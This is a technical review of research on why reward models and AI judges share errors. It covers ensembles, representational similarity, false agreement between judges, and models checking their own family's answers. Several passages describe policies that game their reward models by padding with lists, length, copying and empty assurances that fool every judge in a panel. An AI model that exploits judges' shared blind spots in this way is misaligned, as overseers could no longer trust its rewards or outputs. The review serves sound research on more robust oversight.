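| | 3 billion | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models with different pretraining chose different responses more than half the time in every row. The gap between the columns is smaller for the largest models, mostly because large models with the same pretraining agree less often than smaller ones do.

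Reward models with the same pretraining also overrate each other's choices. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average reward of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models fine-tuned from the same pretraining gave those picks 2.63, and models from other pretrainings gave them 2.35. (A small penalty during training kept the rewards of different models on comparable scales.)

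Changing the fine-tuning seed lowered the reward by 0.25, and changing the pretraining as well lowered it by another 0.28. At the smallest size, the change in pretraining accounted for nearly three quarters of the total drop. The score of 2.35 may be too high, because all 25 models could share further errors.

These differences made ensembles more useful when their members had different pretraining. The next table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger T5 reward model. Both ensembles averaged the rewards of five members.

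| Parameters per member | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At every size, ensembles of reward models with different pretrainings gained more than twice as much as ensembles with the same pretraining. Size mattered even more, since a single model with 770 million parameters beat an ensemble of five smaller models with 1.1 billion parameters in total.

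Using different pretrainings helped more in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the KL penalty on a chatbot policy from 0.05 to 0.025. The larger model's score for the policy fell from 1.03 to −0.35 when the policy was trained with a single reward model, and from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining. It fell only from 1.75 to 1.22 when the members had different pretrainings.

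### Habits that the ensembles did not prevent

Even with five pretrainings, some policies learned to exploit the whole ensemble. About 8% of the replies in the chatbot preference data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, lists appeared in about half of the replies, both from the policy trained on the ensemble and from those trained on three of its five members. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post.

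On the factual-support task, by contrast, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of its members. A summary that makes fewer claims gives a judge less to mark as unsupported. Combining reward models with different pretraining helped little here, which Eisenstein and colleagues attribute to all the models giving high scores to this same simple strategy.

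Ensembles may measure uncertainty reasonably well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, if five reward models all learned from ordinary-length summaries to give length a small positive weight, they would disagree little about a summary twice as long, because each would extend the same trend.

### Why shared errors limit an average

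Suppose each of J judges gives a response its true quality plus an error. If each error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

V = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bases its analysis on this formula. V shrinks towards zero as J grows if the errors are independent, but it never falls below ρσ² if they are positively correlated.

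For best-of-16, suppose that quality and the judges' errors follow bell curves, that quality is independent of the errors, and that quality and each judge's error have variance 1. The highest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77. If V is the variance of the judges' mean error, quality makes up 1/(1 + V) of the variance in the mean score, so the chosen response is on average 1.77/√(1 + V) better than the mean response. The judges overrate it by V times that amount on average.

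| Judges | Error correlation | V | Quality of the choice | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| Unlimited | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.05 |

Adding a second judge raises quality by 0.19 if its errors are independent of the first judge's, but by only 0.03 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the correlated case, adding more such judges cannot raise the total gain above 0.07. An error-free judge would reach a quality of 1.77.

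The quality figures assume bell curves, though the formula for V does not. Under these assumptions, quality keeps rising as n grows, so the example cannot reproduce the fall in quality that real searches show. A few extreme errors can cause that fall. In the earlier example with three responses, the bad response C had a reward of 0.64. If every member of an ensemble gives C that reward, the average is also 0.64, and best-of-100 still picks C whenever it appears among the samples.

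*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a related limit without assuming bell curves. The reward models are drawn independently from some distribution, such as repeated runs of one training procedure, and the policy maximises their mean reward minus a KL penalty. As the number of reward models n grows, the policy's true quality approaches what it would be if the policy used the average reward over the whole distribution, at a rate of 1/√n. If that average is wrong about lists, a larger ensemble converges on the same mistake.

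#### What disagreement leaves out

Correlated errors make such mistakes harder to detect from disagreement among the judges. Afrin and Shihab show that when the errors of J judges have equal variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the expected variance of the judges' scores around their mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. For two judges with σ² = 1, that is 0.5 when the errors are independent and 0.1 when their correlation is 0.8. The judges with correlated errors therefore look more trustworthy, although their mean score is less accurate.

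The judges' scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives each list one extra point, the scores are the same as they would be if lists were one point better. This may partly explain why disagreement predicted error so poorly in Gleave and Irving's experiment.

#### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Afrin and Shihab also estimated how much real panels gain from averaging. Four judges reduced the variance of the error about as much as 1.5 independent judges would. These panels could not show whether mixing model families helps, because both two-judge panels came from a single family. The researchers measured errors against another learned judge's scores, so any noise in those scores looks like an error that all four judges share.

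Suppose that the four judges' errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.3, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.1 independent judges. If the reference judge adds independent noise with variance 0.5, the measured variance rises to 1.5 and the measured covariance rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The measured correlation is then 0.53, and the panel appears equivalent to only 1.5 independent judges. The estimate may therefore understate how good the panel is.

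A test on grade-school maths avoided this problem by checking the answers. Five judges scored 32 solutions per problem from a very weak model, whose attempts were correct about 3% of the time. The solution with the highest mean score was correct for 10% of the 120 test problems, while a perfect judge would have found a correct one for about 37%. The full panel beat the average single judge by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was reliably better than the mean.

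### Shared pretraining or shared preference data?

The experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues separates three sources of error. One part changes with the fine-tuning seed, another with the pretraining seed, and the rest is common to all 25 reward models. Suppose their variances are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 (invented numbers), for a total of 1. Averaging five models that share a pretraining seed shrinks only the first part, which leaves a variance of 0.04 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.84. If the five models have different pretraining seeds, the second part also shrinks, and the total falls to 0.68. This order matches the experiment's ranking, with the mixed ensemble best and the single model worst.

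The ensemble with different pretrainings did better than the one with different fine-tunings. Since the two were otherwise alike, this is good evidence that shared pretraining causes shared errors. The gap between them probably understates the effect of sharing a base model, because the five pretrainings used the same architecture and drew on the same web text, so anything missing from that text is likely to be missing from all five.

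Some of the errors that reward models share come from the preference data. The larger T5 model that judged the policies had trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated some comparisons with PaLM 2, a language model that had not trained on those preferences and was prompted to choose the better response. These comparisons showed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as policies drifted further from their starting point. The T5 judge may have learned some of the same errors as the ensembles from the shared data. However, PaLM 2 also had different pretraining and judged through a prompt instead of a reward head, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

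These habits seem to have different sources. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and reinforcement learning greatly amplified both. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the labels contain no simple preference for them. The reward models may have learned to favor lists from pretraining, or from something that often accompanies lists, such as detail.

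Other experiments keep the base model and vary the preference data. Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from training each ensemble member on a different random half of the preference pairs, perhaps because both halves share any bias in the full dataset. In an earlier experiment described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate parts of a dataset and optimised a policy against one of them. Both rewards rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The sample of preferences therefore makes some difference, though randomness in fine-tuning may have contributed to the gap.

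Reward models differ more when they are trained to represent different preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained eight reward models from fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, and together they matched the split of annotators' votes better than any single reward model could. The eight models also favoured noticeably different responses, so reward models with the same base model can have different preferences. They could still share factual errors. For example, all eight might miss the same wrong refund date.

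### Judges from different model families

Combining reward models from different model families varies the architecture and the pretraining text as well as the seed. Zhang and colleagues combined reward models built on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, two models that handle both images and text. Adding a third, built on the text model Qwen3, raised average accuracy on text from 80.7% to 82.7%. They attribute the gain to the ensemble's diversity, but the third model was trained only on text, so the gain may have come from its being better at judging text.

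Different families do not guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models in general make substantially correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger among more accurate models.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a mixed panel under much stronger optimisation pressure. Their judges were prompted language models, not reward models with heads. They trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school maths, asking a judge whether each answer was correct and using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. With the model as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

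The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four judges: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Most of the judges accepted the same empty reasoning patterns.

Averaging log-probabilities makes it hard to earn a high reward by fooling only some of the judges. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four gave it 0.31. The collapse is therefore fairly strong evidence that the judges share a weakness.

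The four judges did not share a pretraining run, and the experiment gave them no common preference data. They may still have learned similar habits from overlapping web text, and all of them received the same leading question. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the judges tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. In a separate run where the model was its own judge, they included the true answer in the judge's prompt for 1% of the training problems, and accuracy fell only slightly.

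## Do models with similar representations make similar errors?

In the maths experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, judges from four model families accepted the same empty assurances, so models can share a weakness without sharing a base model. This may be because capable models develop similar hidden states no matter who trains them. Researchers can measure how similar two models' hidden states are, but a high similarity score is weak evidence that the models make the same mistakes.

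### Comparing two sets of hidden states

To compare the representations of two models, researchers run the same texts through both and look at how the texts relate to each other within each one. They don't match the models coordinate by coordinate because coordinate 7 may respond to French text in one model and to politeness in another, and the models may not have the same number of coordinates.

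For each model, representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between the hidden states of every pair of texts, which gives 28 distances for eight texts. The RSA score is the correlation between the two models' lists of distances, usually after converting the distances to ranks.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works from the coordinates. Put one model's hidden states in a matrix X, with one row per text, and the other's in a matrix Y, and subtract each column's average. The linear version is

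CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of states is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no coordinate in one model correlates with any coordinate in the other.

Suppose eight answers cover every combination of long or short, right or wrong, and formal or casual. Three models each have two coordinates:

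| Model | Large coordinate (±5) | Small coordinate (±1) | CKA with model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | length | correctness | 1 |
| B | length | formality | 0.998 |
| C | formality | correctness | 0.002 |

For A and B, the only nonzero entry of YᵀX is 8 × 25 = 200, so CKA is 200²/(200² + 8²), or 0.998. RSA on ranked distances gives 0.76. But B has the same hidden state for a right and a wrong answer of equal length and formality, so no head on B can rank every right answer above every wrong one, as a head on A can. The CKA between A and C is close to zero, but heads with weights (0, 1) would give identical rewards on both.

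*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that a direction's effect on CKA grows with the square of its variance.

 In the example, length has 25 times the variance of correctness and so 625 times the influence on the score.

Trained networks show the same imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features, one easy and one hard. It reported both correctly on unseen data, and a linear layer read both from the last hidden state. But the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in that state and the hard one for about 5%. The network looked very similar under RSA to one that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from one that had learned only the hard feature.

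*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares models only along the dimensions that matter for a decision. In a reward model with a linear head, the reward depends only on the hidden state's component along a single direction, u, so comparing rewards is a better test of shared errors than comparing whole hidden states.

### The convergence hypothesis

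*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as models grow and train on more varied data and tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares two models by finding the k nearest neighbours of each input in each model's representation, then computing the share of neighbours that the models have in common. Among 78 image models, those that solved more benchmark tasks shared more neighbours with each other. Language models that predicted text better also shared more neighbours with image models when the language models were given Wikipedia captions and the image models were given the matching pictures.

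Huh and colleagues suggest that training on more tasks leaves models less room to differ, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They also note that models may not fully converge if their data capture different things. Touch, for instance, conveys shape but not colour. By the same reasoning, models that learn from similar web text could converge on representations with the same gaps.

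Later work supports parts of the hypothesis. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes methods that translate one model's vectors into another's without paired examples, using only the geometry of each set of vectors. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds that raw RSA and CKA scores are affected by factors irrelevant to the task. After correcting for these, it finds a shared core in networks that solve hard tasks.

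*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) questions measurements of representational similarity because larger models can look more alike by chance. The expected CKA between unrelated representations is positive and grows with the ratio of coordinates to texts. Many studies also report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so their best match tends to be higher by chance.

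To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the texts for one model, recompute the score many times, and count only similarity above what shuffling produces. After this correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

But that agreement may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of images and captions with more data. An image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours when there were 1,024 examples to choose from, but 0.8% when there were 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. In a huge one, it is a car in the same pose for the image model and a caption about the same make for the language model.

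Language models also differ from each other over fine distinctions. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 of them on web text. RSA averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of texts but only about 0.10 for the closest neighbours. Distances between close neighbours span a narrow range, which tends to lower any correlation and may explain part of this drop.

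These results limit what we can infer about reward models from convergence. Many of the hardest comparisons are between close neighbours, such as a working program and a broken one that differ in one character. Two models can both represent these programs as being about prime numbers, even if only one model's hidden states separate the working program from the broken one.

### Similar states, different answers

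Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether similar hidden states go with similar answers. They gave language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. For each pair of models, they sorted the problems by how the two models answered and computed CKA within each group. The table gives averages over 91 pairs.

| Problems on which the two models gave | CKA |
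|---|---|
| the same answer | 0.906 |
| different answers | 0.951 |
| two right answers | 0.897 |
| two wrong answers | 0.959 |
| one right and one wrong answer | 0.935 |

The states were more alike when the models gave different answers than when they gave the same one, so a high CKA did not mean that the models would give the same answer, right or wrong. The states were also more alike when both models were wrong than when both were right, which on its own might suggest that similar representations cause shared errors.

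The groups in the table differ in size, and CKA tends to be higher on fewer texts, so chance may explain some of the differences. Comparing 201 hard problems with 224 easy ones largely avoids this, and CKA was again higher on the hard problems (0.897 against 0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

Usama and Chang also measured CKA between untrained models, whose weights were random. It averaged 0.864, compared with 0.612 between trained models in the same test. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the transformer design and the shared input, and training made these models less alike. The experiment used ordinary language models, and a reward head might rely on directions that barely affect CKA.

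### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Researchers can also count shared errors directly, without comparing hidden states. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* did this with multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the study took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

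| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Suppose instead that one wrong option accounts for 70% of errors, another for 20% and the third for 10%. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they then choose the same option 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models.

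Differences between pairs of models are more informative, because every pair faces the same questions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with other features held fixed, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer raised agreement by 2.2 points. The architecture label does not show whether two models share pretrained weights or only a design, so the 7.6-point figure does not isolate the effect of sharing a base model.

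On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on 13.5 percentage points more of their joint errors than two average models did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes. One reason could be that better models no longer make errors on easy questions, so most of their remaining errors are on questions that mislead all models.

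The most extreme pair on HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A developer who picks judges from two different companies could therefore still end up with two that are nearly identical.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, examined whether the way models write can warn of correlated failure. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately. They then removed the effects of length and character frequencies, so that the remaining difference reflects shared phrasing and structure.

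Pairs of models with more distinct writing shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was modest (−0.22). The baseline came from the wrong answers of the other 36 models, so wrong options that many models choose are unlikely to explain the correlation. Models can share writing habits because of their weights, later training or the prompt, so the result does not show that the backbone is the cause.

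### When two judges accept the same false claim

Agreement between judges is dangerous when both approve something false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

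FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is what independent errors would give, and the rest comes from correlation. The formula shows why a more diverse pair of judges can be a worse one:

| Error rates | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% and 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% and 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% |

Replacing the second judge with an equally accurate but more independent one removes about a fifth of the shared errors. But if the more independent judge is wrong twice as often, there are more shared errors than before the replacement.

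#### Text outputs and probes

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews.

They obtained verdicts from each model in two ways. They asked whether the claim was true and took the probability of "Yes", and they trained linear probes on the final layer's hidden states using labelled claims. The probes were logistic regression and a mass-mean probe, whose direction is the difference between the average states for true and false claims.

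The models tended to answer "Yes" in their text outputs, and pairs of models accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time. For a fairer comparison, the researchers adjusted the threshold for each model's text output so that it accepted as many claims as the model's probe did. The table shows the two parts of the formula for false agreement, using mass-mean probes.

| | Text outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
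| Expected from error rates alone | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were no more independent than the outputs' errors, with an average correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25. Logistic probes gave a similar result. They reduced false agreement from 14.5% to 8.8%, although their errors were more correlated than the outputs' errors.

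The comparison favours probes in one respect, because they were trained on labelled claims and the outputs were not. Training both probes in a pair on the same claims may also have made their errors more alike. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.04 for logistic probes and did not fall for mass-mean probes.

#### Crossing model families

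A common way to seek independent judges is to choose them from different model families. Here this lowered the correlation but hardly changed the number of shared errors:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

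Two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without them, mixed pairs still had less correlated errors. False agreement was about one percentage point lower with mass-mean probes and unchanged with logistic ones. The false agreement rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor guide for choosing which two judges to combine.

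Sharing a base model could also have a larger effect than this result suggests. The same-family pairs include a model and its own pretrained version, which share most of their training, and models of very different sizes, which do not share weights. Averaging over both could hide a strong effect in the closest pairs.

#### Were the shared errors missing from the hidden states?

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find the false claims among those that both probes had accepted. They scored each method by how often it ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one, where random guessing gives 50%. A detector trained for this purpose on both models' hidden states reached 82% with mass-mean probes. A detector that used only one of the models did just as well.

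Logistic probes trained simply to recognise truth did better still, at 90%, using the same hidden states as the mass-mean probes that had accepted the false claims. In many of these cases, then, the hidden states contained evidence of the error, but the mass-mean probes weighted it wrongly. Two judges can evidently share an error that neither backbone makes unavoidable.

The detectors were less reliable on new data. When the researchers trained detectors on four datasets and tested them on the fifth, the figure fell to about 65%, and some did worse than guessing.

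### Finding shared errors without labels

The formula needs labels that show which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this need by pairing contradictory claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one is true, so a judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two judges each accept both claims, they share an error, and we can tell this without doing the arithmetic.

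Suppose two judges assess 100 such pairs. Both judges accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. False agreement is 10%, and the 6 contradictions alone prove that it is at least 6%. Gorbett and colleagues call this lower bound the consistency floor.

In the other four pairs, at least one judge accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. That judge is consistent, and without labels its verdict looks the same as a correct one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts cannot give a better lower bound without further assumptions about which claims are true.

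The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on the judge. With the thresholds adjusted, it was 30% to 78% for text outputs, depending on the dataset. For probes, it was 5% to 77%. The probes had trained on both claims in each pair, so they learned to answer consistently even when they were wrong. A low floor therefore doesn't show that two judges rarely share errors.

### Other reasons for judges to err alike

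Judges can also agree on a wrong answer because of how people labelled the data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two kinds of judge on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. Three of the judges were language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before giving a verdict. The others, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

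The researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded items and checked whether the language models made the same errors. The expected share of matching errors is how often each language model gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label.

| Decision model | Errors repeated by the language models | Expected if independent |
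|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Jev's backbone is not public. The Decider is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, so its developer did not build it on any of the three language models that repeated its errors. At least four other explanations are possible, and the study offers some evidence on each.

The human raters had each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges received rewritten criteria. If raters had learned to reserve the lowest grades for very poor essays, judges without that instruction would all be too harsh in the same way. On one set of learners' essays, 36% of the human grades were in the top two levels, compared with at most about 4% of the grades from Jev and from each of the three language models. But the Decider read the same criteria and, in one of its modes, matched the labels 51.0% of the time, almost as often as individual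 raters did (51.4%), so lacking the raters' conventions does not force every judge to be too harsh.

Jev's developer warns that Jev may take negations and the scope of a question too literally. The language models were told to pay attention to both, yet they repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when they reasoned more. A weakness unique to Jev cannot explain these shared errors, but all the judges may read some criteria too literally.

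Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable verdicts that differed from the majority or the rounded average. Shared errors also occurred on items where the raters were unanimous, so disagreement is only part of the explanation.

Judges with different backbones can learn the same tendencies from shared training text. For example, the Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples, and one of the three language models is from the same family as that model. The developers of Jev and the three language models have not disclosed their training data, so outsiders can't check how much the data overlaps.

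Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. They suggest giving the judges the raters' original instructions, or examples of essays at each level. Another test would be to give the rewritten criteria to people with no training in grading. If those people made the same errors as the judges, the criteria would be the likely cause; if they didn't, the judges' shared training would become a more likely explanation.

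### How to isolate the backbone

A clean test would vary the base model and the preference data separately. The experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues changed the pretraining seed but kept the same architecture and web text. With two base models, two preference datasets and two random seeds, a developer could train eight reward models, which form 28 pairs:

| What the two reward models share | Number of pairs |
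|---|---|
| Base model and preference data | 4 |
| Base model only | 8 |
| Preference data only | 8 |
| Neither | 8 |

If pairs of reward models that share only a base model have more correlated errors than pairs that share neither a base model nor training data, the base model contributes to shared errors. The same comparison using pairs that share only training data gives the effect of the data. A real experiment would need more than two base models, since one unusual model could otherwise determine the result.

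The test items should have answers that a program or proof can check, so that grading conventions and disagreements among raters don't affect the results. The researchers should report error rates as well as correlations, because the formula for false agreement depends on both. Pairs of models with the same error rates would give the fairest comparison.

Even this design would not show which part of pretraining matters, because base models usually differ in both architecture and text. Pretraining the same architecture on two separate collections of text would isolate the effect of the text. To find out whether a shared error comes from the backbone or the head, researchers could train new probes on the frozen hidden states of both models. If the probes separate right from wrong responses on the items that both reward models misjudged, the backbones contained the information and the heads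 did not use it.

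## Does a judge that shares the policy's backbone miss the policy's errors?

A reward model and the policy it scores can share the errors of a common backbone, just as two reward models can. Developers commonly start both from the same fine-tuned language model, and there is a simple argument that this is risky. A policy makes mistakes where its hidden states fail to separate right continuations from wrong ones. A reward model that starts from the same weights computes similar states, so it scores those wrong continuations about as highly as right ones. Optimisation then removes only the mistakes that the reward model can detect.

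The argument is strongest for missing facts. If the base model's training data didn't include a bus timetable, the policy can only guess when the last bus leaves, and a reward model built on the same base model can't separate good guesses from bad ones. A reward model with different pretraining might be able to, because its data could have included the timetable.

### Where the argument can fail

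Some mistakes come from sampling rather than from a gap in the hidden states. A policy picks its words at random, according to their probabilities. If it gives the correct time, 22:40, a probability of 70% and 23:10 a probability of 30%, it names the wrong time in three answers out of ten, even though its hidden states make the correct one more likely. A head on the same states could learn to catch such mistakes. SWIFT, for example, used the policy's own hidden states to choose better MATH solutions.

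A reward model with a frozen backbone may compute exactly the same states that the policy computed while writing. But its head scores the answer from the final state, once the answer is complete, whereas the policy had to choose each word before the rest was written. If the last line contradicts the first, the head may be able to detect it. Preference training and reinforcement learning then change the two networks in different ways.

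A judge and a policy with identical hidden states can still make different errors, because the judge's head is trained on different labels. A model can also recognise answers that it can't write. For example, one model judged round trips accurately but never produced a valid one.

The claim about optimisation also needs correcting. If 22:40 and 23:10 get the same reward, the KL-penalised objective keeps their probabilities at 70% and 30% however hard we optimise. The wrong time becomes more likely only if the reward model scores it above the correct one. With λ = 0.02, a reward advantage of just 0.05 raises its probability from 30% to 84%.

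An undetected mistake can still become more important, because the other mistakes disappear. Suppose a judge accepts or rejects 1,000 answers:

| Answers | Before | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 540 |
| Wrong, and the judge rarely notices | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong, and the judge usually notices | 300 | 30 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 82%, so the judge is useful. But the mistakes it rarely detects grow from a quarter of all mistakes to three quarters.

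### Models that check their own family's answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much such filtering helps. They had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and check each other's solutions. The judges were prompted language models that reasoned before giving a verdict, not reward heads. The main measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the example above, it is 22 points.

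Gains from checking were smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of another model in its family, and usually largest across families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. The more similar two models' written solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong answers the judge accepted, even when the models came from different families.

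The difference in gains may come partly from how much room each solver has to improve. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from any judge. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is strong, but many of the solvers it checks from other families are weaker. The rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers isn't limited in this way, though a strong solver's remaining mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot.

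Strong models may also have checked their work already, which would leave fewer errors for a further check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Models with different family labels can also share a backbone. Lu and colleagues count a pretrained model and its post-trained version as different families. Their DeepSeek models are so small that they are probably the distilled versions, built on Qwen and Llama models. Counting pairs that share a backbone as "cross-family" could make the effect of sharing one look smaller than it is.

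Gains also varied by task, and were higher in mathematics and logic, including Sudoku, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. They were lower on factual questions, where a judge needs the same knowledge as the solver. We would expect this if missing facts are the blind spots that a judge and a policy most often share.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also found that a model is a poor judge of its own candidate answers. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the answers, a panel of models from other families chose better ones than DeepSeek-V3.2 did on all seven benchmarks. But the panel also had several judges instead of one, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the backbone.

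Self-checking can help. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a larger Qwen model was better than a smaller one at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, while a DeepSeek model of similar size to the larger Qwen did this poorly. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists reasons a model can catch its own mistakes without changing its weights. It can compare several attempts, concentrate on one disputed claim, or look up a source it missed while writing. A prompted judge with tools can do all of this, but a reward head gets only one pass through the text.

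### Judges give higher scores to similar models

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, tests the effect of similarity without relying on family labels. It measures how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy predicts. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs. The similarity score is

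κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 is the maximum.

Suppose every question has four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 0.6. Then c_exp is 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or about 0.41. If c_obs is 0.65, κ is about 0.40. Unlike a count of shared errors, κ distinguishes two models that choose the same wrong answer from two that choose different ones.

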